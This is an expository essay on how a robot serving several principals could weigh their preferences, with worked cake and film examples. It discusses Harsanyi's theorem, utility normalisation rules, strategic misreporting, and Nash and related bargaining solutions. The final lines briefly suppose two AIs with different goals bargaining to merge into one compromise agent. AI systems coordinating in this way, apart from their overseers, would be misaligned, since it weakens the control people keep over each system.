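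Amartya Sen made this point against Harsanyi in the 1970s and 1980s. He accepted the theorem but thought it gave only "linearity", as *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes him. On Sen's view, the utility numbers have no meaning beyond predicting choices between lotteries, and the theorem involves "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could add up to social welfare.

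John Weymark, who surveyed the dispute in 1991, added that even the linearity depends on how we write the numbers. Suppose we square Alice's expected utility for every lottery. The coin toss for the whole cake goes from 15 to 225, and half a cake goes from 20 to 400. Squaring keeps positive numbers in order, so the new numbers rank all lotteries as before, but a lottery's number is no longer the average of its outcomes' numbers. If we do the same for Bob, a robot that used to add their expected utilities can add the square roots of the new numbers and make exactly the same choices. So we can't conclude that welfare adds up just because one convenient way of representing the preferences uses a sum.

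If this is right, giving Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weights doesn't amount to equal concern for their welfare.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument, first published in 1953, that directly involves comparisons between people. He imagined an observer who is about to take either Alice's place or Bob's, with an equal chance of each. The observer has consistent preferences over gambles and satisfies what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the *Principle of Acceptance*, which says that an observer who knew they would become Alice, with her tastes and other traits, would rank gambles exactly as she does. The morally better option is the one this observer prefers.

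Suppose the observer puts becoming Alice at 0 if she gets no cake and at 90 if she gets all of it. Because the observer shares her attitude to gambles, half a cake must be two thirds of the way up, at 60. Suppose that becoming Bob is worth 50 without cake and 80 with all of it, and therefore 70 with half. The observer then values the three options like this:

- all to Alice: ½ × 90 + ½ × 50 = 70
- split: ½ × 60 + ½ × 70 = 65
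- all to Bob: ½ × 0 + ½ × 80 = 40

This argument separates scale from standing. A person's standing is the observer's chance of becoming that person, which would be ¾ for Alice if she represented three people and Bob represented one. The scale comes from how much difference the cake makes to the observer in each person's place, which is 90 in Alice's and 30 in Bob's. Bob's comfortable starting point of 50 doesn't affect the choice, since it adds 25 to every option.

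The argument doesn't explain where the 90 and the 30 come from. The Principle of Acceptance determines how the observer ranks gambles once they are Alice, but not how being Alice without cake compares with being Bob without cake. Another observer, equally rational and sympathetic, could swap the two numbers and give the cake to Bob. So the argument shows what kind of judgement the scale expresses, but we still have to make that judgement. Sen thought that this theorem, too, was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense".

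(John Rawls later made a similar observer famous. Rawls's observer may not use probabilities and looks only at the worst position they might end up in. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Harsanyi answered him persuasively.)

Harsanyi also argued that we can't avoid these comparisons. Someone who bets consistently has to act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even with very little evidence, and someone who meets his premises likewise has to act as if they compared gains between people. This seems right about the robot. With weights of ¾ for Alice and ¼ for Bob, it will take up to three units from Bob to give Alice one, whatever its designers believe about comparing the two. But the comparison implied by an agent's choices can be wrong, just as a consistent bettor can be badly wrong about the odds.

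### Connecting utility with well-being

Judgements about when two people are equally well off can help fix the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk propose a *Principle of Impartiality*, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally well off when neither has cake, and Alice with a whole cake is exactly as well off as Bob with half. Then "Alice gets the whole cake and Bob gets nothing" and "Bob gets half, Alice gets nothing and the robot throws away the rest" differ only in who is at which level. They must be equally good, so 30w₁ = 20w₂, and the weights are 0.4 for Alice and 0.6 for Bob. This derivation relies on two judgements that people are equally well off, and we don't have to measure any amounts of well-being.

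The principle also implies that Alice and Bob must be equally cautious about well-being. If half a cake brings Alice to the level Bob reaches with a quarter, Bob's utility for a quarter must be 20 × 0.4/0.6, or about 13.3. If his choices between gambles give a different number, no weights can satisfy the principle. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it incredible that people's attitudes to risk must agree in this way, but they use this requirement to support *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, that one gamble is better for someone than another exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. If everyone must have the same attitude to risk, neutrality seems the least arbitrary one. Bernoulli's hypothesis would resolve Sen's objection, since it makes differences in utility proportional to differences in well-being. But it sounds wrong on its own, because it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing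 all your well-being is as good for you as keeping what you have.

John Broome thinks this order of explanation is backwards. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he holds that when we judge it would be better if Alice had the cake than if Bob did, we are already judging that it would benefit her more, rather than measuring the two benefits first and then deciding how to weigh them. On his view, the weights in the theorem express our comparisons of people's good.

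Broome's view makes it impossible to say that Alice's benefit is smaller than Bob's but should count for more. It merges scale and standing into one judgement again, which suits a theory of overall good better than an agreement between owners. Someone who thinks Alice should have more influence because she paid for the robot isn't claiming that cake does her more good. Broome's view also goes beyond the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel, who argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons between people.

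Broome also suggests that if well-being has no definite quantities to begin with, we can use Bernoulli's hypothesis to define them. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, argues that words like "well-being" were never precise enough to pick out one quantity. In her analogy, reported by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, we can tell which of two boxes in a warehouse is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean either twice the volume or twice the side, which is eight times the volume. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi went as far towards defending utilitarianism, on this issue, as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, was less convinced by an earlier reply from Broome and Mathias Risse that relied on measurement theory. He accepted that they had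 noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but found their proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

Sen could accept the point about boxes and still resist the conclusion, because gambles aren't the only way to measure well-being. Health economists sometimes use time instead. If *n* years in some state are as good as one year in a good state, they give that state the number 1/*n*, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Another method counts the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice, so more sensitive people gain more from the same rise in income. Either method can give different numbers from gambles. If "well-being" is indeterminate, using gambles is a choice, and someone who prefers another of these methods hasn't made a mistake.

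Fleurbaey and Mongin try to give Sen the independent concept he asked for. They imagine a classical utilitarian, like Bentham, who already has a number for each person's welfare in every outcome and ranks outcomes by the sum. Crucially, they assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions of consistent preferences and Pareto indifference. They prove that her welfare numbers must then be the same as the utilities from gambles, apart from their zeros and units.

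To see why, suppose instead that each person's welfare is the square root of their utility from gambles. If Alice's and Bob's utilities are (16, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 16), the square roots always add up to 4, so the utilitarian is indifferent between all three. By Harsanyi's theorem she must also rank them by some weighted sum b₁x + b₂y. Indifference between (16, 0) and (4, 4) requires b₂ = 3b₁, while indifference between (0, 16) and (4, 4) requires b₁ = 3b₂. Only weights of zero satisfy both. (The general proof needs enough variety in the outcomes, so that people's welfare can vary independently.)

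So anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin see two ways to resist this argument: deny that the conditions have anything to do with utilitarianism, or reject the conditions. A utilitarian who thinks people are too cautious for their own good has a motive to reject Pareto indifference, because she won't want to defer to them when they choose safe options that give everyone less welfare on average.

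Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that even if the defence succeeds, the weights may be unequal, which they call a weakness from a utilitarian perspective. Equal weights require a further axiom. Greaves's notes mention versions of Harsanyi's theorem that add *anonymity*, the requirement that it makes no difference which person has which preferences.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A robot may know a lot about its principals' preferences and very little about their welfare. Several rules therefore calculate a common unit from the preferences alone. The simplest is *range normalisation*, which gives each principal's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1:

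Vᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ).

The robot then adds up the V's. Alice and Bob each have V's of 0, 2/3 and 1 for no cake, half and all of it, whether Alice's original numbers were 0, 20 and 30 or 0, 60 and 90. Splitting the cake scores 4/3, and giving all of it to either of them scores 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for this rule in 1999 and called it *relative utilitarianism*. It resembles range voting, in which voters score each candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins.

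Range normalisation deals with one kind of *utility monster*, Robert Nozick's name for someone who gets so much more utility from resources than everyone else that a utilitarian would have to give them everything. If we add raw numbers, anyone whose numbers are large enough is a utility monster. With range normalisation, nobody can contribute more than 1 to the total.

This protection has a drawback. If Alice is starving and Bob is barely interested, they may still accept exactly the same gambles over cake. Range normalisation then gives them the same numbers, and the robot splits the cake. Any rule that depends only on preferences and ignores names must do the same, because Alice's hunger and Bob's mild appetite don't show up as different preferences. Range normalisation also requires everybody to have a best and a worst outcome. If a principal would always risk what they have for an even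 chance of some better outcome, there may be no best outcome to call 1.

Economists often use money as the common unit instead. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist who can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price lowers the students' *consumer surplus*, the value they get beyond what they pay, from $10,000 to $2,500. It raises the adults' surplus from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars goes up. Peitler and Schlag then scale each group's surplus so that 1 means getting the product at cost. The students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, the single price is worse overall on this scale. They also show that the result in money can depend on which good we treat as money.

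### Giving everyone the same variance

Range normalisation uses only the best and worst outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that we should equalise the *variance*, the average squared distance of someone's utilities from their mean. We divide each principal's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance:

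Vᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − meanᵢ) / standard deviationᵢ.

"Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons" proposes scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, and claims that this most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. It proposes the same method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true and want to weigh several.

To compare the rules, suppose the robot has to choose one of four films for Alice and Bob:

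| | Comedy | Thriller | Musical | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Both already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation just adds the columns. The comedy wins with 1.2, against 1.0 for the thriller.

Under variance normalisation, Alice's mean is 0.5 and every film is 0.5 away from it, so her standard deviation is 0.5 and we multiply her numbers by 2. Bob's mean is 0.35, his variance is 0.1475 and his standard deviation is about 0.384, so we multiply his numbers by about 2.60. We can ignore the means because they shift every film's total by the same amount. The comedy scores 2 + 0.52 = 2.52 and the thriller scores 2.60, so the thriller wins.

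The rules disagree because Alice's utilities are all at the extremes and most of Bob's are close together. After subtracting the mean, we can treat each person's utilities as a vector with one component for each film. Under range normalisation Alice's vector has length 1 and Bob's has length 0.77, so their sum points closer to Alice's direction than to Bob's. Variance normalisation makes the vectors equally long.

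In a post on the Alignment Forum, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, another rule sets the distance between a principal's mean and maximum to 1. That distance is what the principal would gain by choosing the film instead of leaving it to a random draw. It is 0.5 for Alice and 0.65 for Bob, so this rule divides Bob's numbers by more than hers:

| What we equalise | Multiply Alice by | Multiply Bob by | Comedy | Thriller | Musical | Documentary |
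|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best minus worst | 1 | 1 | **1.20** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| standard deviation | 2 | 2.60 | 2.52 | **2.60** | 2.00 | 0.52 |
| best minus mean | 2 | 1.54 | **2.31** | 1.54 | 2.00 | 0.31 |

All three rules treat Alice and Bob alike, in the sense that swapping their preferences would swap their multipliers. But Bob's multiplier is 1, 1.30 or 0.77 times Alice's, depending on which is used, so the principle of treating everyone equally isn't enough to choose between the rules.

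### What belongs on the list of options?

Variance normalisation depends on how many times we list an option. Suppose the film service has two copies of the thriller. Alice's utilities over the five entries are now 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and Bob's are 0.2, 1, 1, 0 and 0.2. His utilities are more spread out over this list, so his multiplier falls to 2.32, while hers rises slightly to 2.04. The comedy now beats the thriller by 2.51 to 2.32, so Bob loses his favourite film because the service listed it twice. The Alignment Forum post includes a test, *cloning indifference*, that is meant to exclude this. We could avoid the problem by giving each film a fixed share of the total, however many copies it has, but then somebody has to decide what counts as the same film.

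Extra copies don't affect range normalisation, but a new extreme does. Suppose we add a holiday for Alice to the list of conceivable outcomes, worth 300 to her and nothing to Bob. Her utilities for none, half or all of the cake shrink to 0, 0.07 and 0.1, while Bob's stay at 0, 0.67 and 1. If the robot has only a cake to give, Bob now gets all of it, and Alice loses her half because of a holiday that nobody is offering her. Bob can therefore gain by adding outcomes to the list that Alice would like much more than cake.

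Scaling utilities only over the options that are actually available can go wrong, as in a case from Pearce that Peitler and Schlag discuss. Under option X, four children get 1001 toys each and a fifth child dies a terrifying death. Under option Y, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, each child's utility is 1 for the option that is better for them and 0 for the other, so X wins by 4 to 1. If we add outcomes in which each of the other children is the one who dies, 1000 toys is almost as good as 1001 on the new scale, so Y scores nearly 5 and X still scores 4.

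Peitler and Schlag turn this into a question about axioms. They start from five conditions on how an agent ranks the options on a menu:

- *Rationality*: its preferences over lotteries are consistent.
- *Strong Pareto*: it respects unanimous preferences, in the strong sense of the previous section.
- *Anonymity*: if people swap preferences with one another, its ranking stays the same.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: its ranking doesn't depend on what people think of options that aren't on the menu.
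- *Menu independence*: removing an option doesn't change how it ranks the rest.

No rule meets all five conditions, a result related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity, and weaken either of the other two. To do this, they call an option *comparable* to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, where different people may need different lotteries. For example, splitting the cake is comparable to the pair "all to Alice" and "all to Bob", because Alice is indifferent between the split and a lottery that gives her the cake with probability 2/3, and Bob between the split and one that gives him the cake with probability 2/3.

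Their weaker version of menu independence says that removing comparable options doesn't change the ranking of the rest. With this axiom and the four others, the agent must scale each person's utility from 0 to 1 over the menu, then add the scaled utilities with equal weights. If they weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives in the same way, the scaling runs over all possible outcomes instead, which is Dhillon and Mertens's rule. Both results require at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* people, so eight for Alice and Bob.

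In the cake example, suppose the menu has only "all to Alice" and "all to Bob". Each option is best for one person and worst for the other. If Alice and Bob swapped preferences and we also swapped the labels on the options, we would be back where we started, so the agent must be indifferent. (Peitler and Schlag have to use the context axiom to show that labels don't matter.) Alice's whole range, from worst to best, therefore counts exactly as much as Bob's. When the split is added, it is comparable to the options already there, so by the axiom the first two options remain tied and the ranges still count equally. The split then wins with a score of 4/3.

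Scale and standing depend on different axioms here. Anonymity makes standing equal. Without it, the agent may multiply the 0–1 utilities by any fixed positive weights. The context axiom fixes the scale. Suppose we weaken it to cover only *redundant* options, for which a single lottery makes everyone indifferent at once. The split isn't redundant, since Alice and Bob need different lotteries, so the weakened axiom wouldn't cover it.

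Other rules then become possible. Peitler and Schlag's rule adds one to each person's expected utility on the 0–1 scale, finds the lottery that maximizes the product of these sums, and uses each person's sum as their weight. For the films, this lottery picks the comedy three times in four and otherwise the thriller. Alice's expected utility is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.4, so their weights are 1.75 and 1.4. The rule is anonymous, but it gives Alice more weight because the lottery suits her better.

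So the axiom that yields equal ranges isn't neutral. It requires that once each person's best and worst outcomes are fixed, adding or removing anything in between doesn't affect the trade-off between people, and supporters of variance normalisation deny this. Dhillon and Mertens's central axiom is easier to accept because it covers only redundant options, but their theorem needs other conditions and a harder proof. Peitler and Schlag also note that it doesn't settle what to do when some people have identical or opposite preferences, as Alice and Carol did.

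They recommend different lists for different purposes. They would scale over the menu for bargaining, because a fair compromise depends on what the parties can achieve, and over all possible outcomes for public policy, because that keeps a series of decisions consistent. They warn that a planner who may tailor the context to each case can justify almost anything. For a robot that makes many decisions for the same principals, the consistency argument seems strong, since scaling over each menu would change the principals' relative weights from one decision to the next. But the principals would then have to agree on a list of possible outcomes before the robot starts work, and they will disagree about whether to include outcomes like the holiday.

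### Exaggerating

So far we have assumed that the robot knows everyone's true utilities. If it instead adds up the utilities people report, Alice can multiply hers by a thousand and get whatever she wants. Normalisation prevents this, but people can still misreport how strongly they prefer some outcomes relative to others.

If both people are honest in the four-film example, the robot using range normalisation picks the comedy, which is worth 0.2 to Bob. Suppose Bob instead claims to care only about the thriller and reports 0, 1, 0 and 0. The comedy, the thriller and the musical now tie with 1 each. If the robot picks one of them at random, Bob's expected utility is (0.2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.4, twice what he gets by being honest.

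Variance normalisation discourages this, at least when people don't know how others will report. Suppose each extra point Bob gives a film raises its chance of winning by the same small amount, at the expense of the others equally. To find his expected gain, we multiply the points he gives each film by how far its true utility is above his average, and add up the results. If his points only have to lie between 0 and 1, he does best by giving 1 to every film above his average and 0 to every film below it, so he gives 1 to the thriller and 0 to the rest. If his points must have a fixed variance, the sum is largest when they rise and fall in exact proportion to his true utilities. Exaggerating his score for one film would leave less variance for the others, and the sum would be smaller.

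If people do know what others will report, honest reporting stops being best. Under variance normalisation, the robot would have picked the thriller, which is worth nothing to Alice. She likes the comedy and the musical equally, but the musical can't win, so giving it points doesn't help her. She reports 1, 0, 0 and 0 instead. Her standard deviation falls to 0.433, so the robot multiplies her numbers by 2.31 instead of 2. The comedy now scores 2.83 and the thriller 2.60, so she gets a film she likes. If Bob expects this, he can hide that he would tolerate the comedy and report only the thriller, as he did before. The comedy and the thriller then tie at 2.31, and the robot has to toss a coin.

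## Weights from bargaining: outside options and the Nash solution

The rules for scaling utilities assume that Alice and Bob will accept whatever the robot does. But if Alice has a cake at home that she prefers to her share, she can walk away. We could instead find the point on the frontier that both would agree to, and then the weights that correspond to it.

### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, and can do so in more than one way. His examples include an employer negotiating with a union and two nations trading with each other. He assumed that both are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The problem then consists of a feasible set and a pair of *outside options*, the expected utilities d₁ and d₂ that the two get if they reach no agreement. The *Nash solution* is the feasible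 point that maximises the product of their gains,

(U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂),

among the points where neither of them loses.

Why the product? Nash derived it from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, lists four:

- *Pareto optimality*: the parties don't leave an improvement unused.
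- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same when the two people trade places, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: rewriting someone's utilities with a new zero or unit doesn't change the deal.
- *Contraction independence*: if the parties would pick some point, and then other options disappear while that point remains, they still pick it.

The Nash solution is the only rule that meets all four. To prove this, we take the point with the largest product of gains and choose units in which each person gains exactly 1 there. In these units, no feasible point has gains that add up to more than 2. If (1.8, 0.4) were feasible, for example, a lottery with a one in ten chance of that point, and otherwise (1, 1), would give (1.08, 0.94). The product of those gains is about 1.015, so (1, 1) wouldn't have had the largest product.

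The feasible set therefore lies on one side of the line where the gains add up to 2. We can draw a square that contains the set, has one side on this line, and looks the same if Alice and Bob trade places. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and Pareto optimality would make (1, 1) the solution. The real set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence, (1, 1) is its solution too.

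The proof doesn't require us to compare Alice's unit of utility with Bob's. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same point still has the largest product. As with range normalisation, the drawback is that Alice's hunger makes no difference unless it changes her outside option or the gambles she would accept.

Nash meant the solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would expect to get. Models of haggling give the prediction some support. If two people take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts the other's offer, the division approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Kıbrıs notes that we can also read the solution as advice to an arbitrator, which is closer to what the designer of a shared robot needs.

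### Giving Alice a cake of her own

If Alice and Bob both get nothing without an agreement, the robot splits the cake. The product of their gains is 20 × 20 = 400, and moving along the frontier in either direction makes it smaller.

Now suppose Alice can bake a small cake for herself that is worth 15 to her, while Bob still has nothing. Let the robot give Alice the whole cake with probability p and otherwise split it. Her expected utility is 20 + 10p, so her gain is 5 + 10p. Bob's gain is 20 − 20p. The product is

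(5 + 10p)(20 − 20p) = 100 + 100p − 200p²,

which is largest at p = ¼. The robot splits the cake three times in four and otherwise gives it all to Alice, which yields (22.5, 15). Alice has gained 2.5 from an oven that she never uses.

What weights does this agreement imply? Write g₁ and g₂ for the two gains at the Nash solution. If a small change of policy adds e₁ to Alice's utility and e₂ to Bob's, where one of these is usually negative, the product changes by about g₂e₁ + g₁e₂. This can't be positive, because the product is already as large as it can be. Dividing by g₁g₂, we find that e₁/g₁ + e₂/g₂ can't be positive either. The robot can use a lottery to move a little way towards any feasible point, so no policy at all scores higher on

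U₁/g₁ + U₂/g₂.

The Nash solution maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights inversely proportional to the gains. Alice gains 7.5 and Bob gains 15, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If we multiplied Alice's utilities by ten, her gain would be 75, and the new weights of 1/6 and 5/6 would cancel the change of unit.

Repeating the calculation for other outside options gives a slightly odd pattern:

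| Alice's outside option | What the robot does | Expected utilities | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always splits | (20, 20) | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 5 | always splits | (20, 20) | 4/7, 3/7 |
| 10 | always splits | (20, 20) | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 15 | splits three times in four, else all to Alice | (22.5, 15) | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 20 | splits half the time, else all to Alice | (25, 10) | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 25 | splits one time in four, else all to Alice | (27.5, 5) | 2/3, 1/3 |

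As Alice's outside option rises from 0 to 10, her weight rises to 2/3 but the robot's behaviour doesn't change. From 10 upwards, her weight stays at 2/3, and the only thing left to negotiate is how often the robot gives her the whole cake. That frequency changes with her outside option, but the weights don't determine it, because at 2/3 the split ties with giving her everything.

*Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, describes working backwards from any point on the frontier to each person's weight. The table shows that the weights aren't always unique, since several sets fit the split.

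### Two problems that Critch left open

Pareto optimality does not depend on outside options, so it permits a machine that serves only one of two nations. Critch therefore regards it as only part of what a negotiation needs and lists several remaining problems. The two he considers easiest both come from flat edges in the set of achievable payoffs.

He calls one of them *BATNA dominance*, short for "best alternative to negotiated agreement". A pair of weights may select a whole edge of the frontier, including points that are worse for somebody than walking away. Suppose Bob could get 10 on his own and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Bob would accept any point from (20, 20) to (25, 10) and refuse the rest of the edge, but a robot that only maximises the weighted sum could choose any point on it.

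The other problem is how to make the robot reach the particular point the parties chose. If Alice and Bob have settled on (22.5, 15), a robot with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 may still split the cake every time. Solving this problem would also solve BATNA dominance, since the parties could choose a point that both prefer to walking away.

Critch suggests changing the players' utility functions very slightly to make the frontier curved, so that each pair of weights picks out one point. This can't work for the cake as it stands, because three outcomes and the lotteries between them form a triangle whatever utilities we assign them. It could work if the robot could cut the cake anywhere, since there would then be a continuous range of outcomes whose utilities we could adjust.

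Alice and Bob could also make the random draw before they build the robot, as with the coin toss that settles which AI to build. Or they could build a robot that maximises the product of their gains directly. That robot would pick the right lottery, but like the AI that Dai asked for, it wouldn't be an expected-utility maximiser.

Maximising the equally weighted sum with the outside options as minimums is less satisfactory. Suppose Alice can get 25 alone. The robot then chooses (25, 10), which gives Bob the whole benefit of cooperating. The Nash solution is (27.5, 5), which gives Alice part of that benefit.

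### Where equal gains and the largest total coincide

A robot that maximises the sum of two people's utilities often disagrees with one that maximises the smaller of the two. If we multiply each person's gain by their Nash weight, the agreement is optimal by both standards. Alice's gain of 7.5 and Bob's gain of 15 both become 5, and no other policy has a larger weighted total.

The converse also holds, for any number of people. Suppose that, with everyone's zero point fixed, there is a scale on which some feasible point gives each person a gain of exactly 1 and no feasible point has a larger total. At any other feasible point where nobody loses, the average gain is at most 1. The product of non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if they are all 1. So the original point has the largest product and is the Nash solution. Given the zero points, then,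 there is always a scale on which the utilitarian and egalitarian choices are the same, and that choice is the Nash solution.

(Egalitarian has to mean that everyone gains equally. If it means only that the smallest gain is as large as possible, the result can fail with three people. Suppose A can gain at most a fixed amount, which costs the others nothing, and we choose a scale on which that amount is tiny. A is then always worst off, and any sensible division between B and C passes both tests.)

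Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, proposed accepting an outcome as the value of a game only if some scaling of the players' utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits Shapley with showing that the Nash solution is the only rule that has this property and doesn't depend on the units of utility.

This is an attractive answer to the problem of scale, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare. When Alice gets an oven and her outside option rises from 0 to 10, her unit counts twice as much relative to Bob's. Cake benefits her as much as it did before, and her weight rises only because she has less to gain from the deal.

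To get this result, someone also has to choose each person's zero point and standing. The choice of zero point matters a great deal, as the oven example shows. The argument above assumes that everyone has equal standing.

### Unequal bargaining power

If we drop symmetry and keep the other three conditions, we get a family of solutions that maximise

(U₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (U₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where the exponents p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and represent each side's *bargaining power*. Anbarci and Sun credit this version to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who published it in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that these are exactly the solutions we get by copying the players and then applying Nash's original rule. A power of ¾ for Alice and ¼ for Bob, for example, is the same as three people who all want what Alice wants bargaining with one Bob.

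The implied weights are now pᵢ/gᵢ, as Matveenko proves in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining*. In the earlier division of a weight into scale and standing, 1/gᵢ is the scale and pᵢ is the standing.

Suppose neither Alice nor Bob has an outside option, but Alice's power is ¾. The robot maximises U₁^¾ × U₂^¼, and the result is (22.5, 15), with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Alice got the same deal with equal power and an oven, so the agreement and the weights alone don't reveal whether her power or her oven explains it. The difference matters if the oven breaks, because Alice would lose an advantage that came from the oven but keep one that came from votes she had bought.

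The exponents represent bargaining power, which the models set differently. In Matveenko's model, the parties compete to shape public opinion, and their power depends on things like access to the media. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the formula to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargainers and set each one's power equal to the probability the person gives it.

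Their paper shows how much depends on what the parties bargain over at one time. Jenny faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories. One cares a little about the first choice, where it favours killing, and a lot about the second, where it favours reducing extinction risk. The other theory disagrees about both choices and cares far more about the first. The four combinations score as follows:

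| | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over the choices separately, and each theory's outside option is its worst result, the Nash solution is a coin toss for each choice, and both theories score 0 on average. If they bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice where it has less at stake, and both score 9.

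Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash solution, since nobody can treat all of life's decisions as one choice. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer a version of the weighted sum for moral uncertainty. They also point out that there's no obvious fact about what would happen if two moral theories failed to agree. Companies and nations do have outside options, so that objection carries less weight here. But the example gives principals a good reason to bargain once over the robot's whole policy, because they will miss trades between decisions if they bargain over each one separately.

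The paper also considers a donor who can divide a budget between two causes, where each theory's utility is proportional to the money its cause receives. The frontier is straight, so no weighted sum is maximized only by dividing the money. If the outside option is the worst result for each theory, the Nash solution gives each cause a share equal to its theory's power. Two companies that share a bank of computers might well prefer such a division. But the Nash solution ranks dividing the budget equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like dividing the money would be equally happy with the coin.

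### Other ways to divide the gains

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different axioms and derived a different unique solution. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have without making the other worse off than their outside option.

To see why someone might want this, suppose neither Alice nor Bob has an outside option, and the robot finds a new way to use the kitchen that is worth 30 to Alice and 18 to Bob. All their earlier options remain available. The Nash solution moves from (20, 20) to (30, 18), so Bob loses 2 because the robot became more capable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (21.4, 21.4), and both gain. Bob would therefore have a motive to stop the robot improving under the Nash solution but not under the Kalai–Smorodinsky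 solution.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has an awkward case. Suppose Bob's doctor forbids him more than half a cake. The Nash solution already gave him half, so it doesn't change. But his best possible gain has fallen from 30 to 20 while Alice's is still 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (22.5, 15). Bob gets less because he lost an option that nobody was going to choose. For an agreement that has to last, Bob's resistance to improvements seems to me the more serious of the two problems only if the robot's abilities will grow, which they probably will for an AI system.

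Two other rules are worth comparing. The *egalitarian* rule gives both parties the same gain in utility, which makes sense only if we already have a common unit. The *mutual worth* rule scales each party's gains so that the largest one they could have is 1, as Kalai and Smorodinsky do, but then maximises the sum. When Alice can get 15 alone and Bob can get nothing, the rules give:

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
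|---|---|---|
| mutual worth (largest sum of scaled gains) | 20 | 20 |
| Nash (largest product of gains) | 22.5 | 15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (equal fractions of the best gain) | 23.6 | 12.9 |
| egalitarian (equal gains) | 25 | 10 |

Rachmilevitch explains that with two parties the Nash solution always falls between the largest sum and the equal division, whether or not we scale the gains this way. This is why it lies between the mutual worth and Kalai–Smorodinsky rows. With three or more parties, someone can do better under the Nash solution than under either the largest sum or the equal division.

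The mutual worth rule produces an ordinary weighted sum, so it's the easiest to build into an expected-utility maximiser. But when the frontier of possible outcomes is straight, a small difference in weights can give one person everything. Suppose Alice brings 101 hours of computing time to a partnership and Bob brings 100, and both value every hour equally. The most Alice could gain is Bob's 100 hours, and the most Bob could gain is Alice's 101. The rule divides each person's gains by the most they could gain, so an hour counts slightly more when it goes to Alice, and she gets all 201. If Bob had brought two more hours, he would have got everything. Alice would turn down a gift of 5 hours for herself if it came with 7 for Bob, because Bob would then get everything.

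The argument for the rule is that if you don't know whom you will be bargaining with, you should expect to gain more from deals that favour you than you lose from the others. Whether this is true depends on whom you expect to meet. If Alice is equally likely to meet someone with slightly more than she has and someone with almost nothing, she has an even chance of losing everything and an even chance of gaining almost nothing. If we forbid deals that leave anyone below their outside option, Alice and Bob each keep the hours they started with, which is also the Nash solution.

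### AIs that merge instead of fighting

Two AIs with different goals might strike a bargain to merge into one agent that pursues a compromise, and we might expect the weights it gives their goals to reflect how strong each AI was before the merger.

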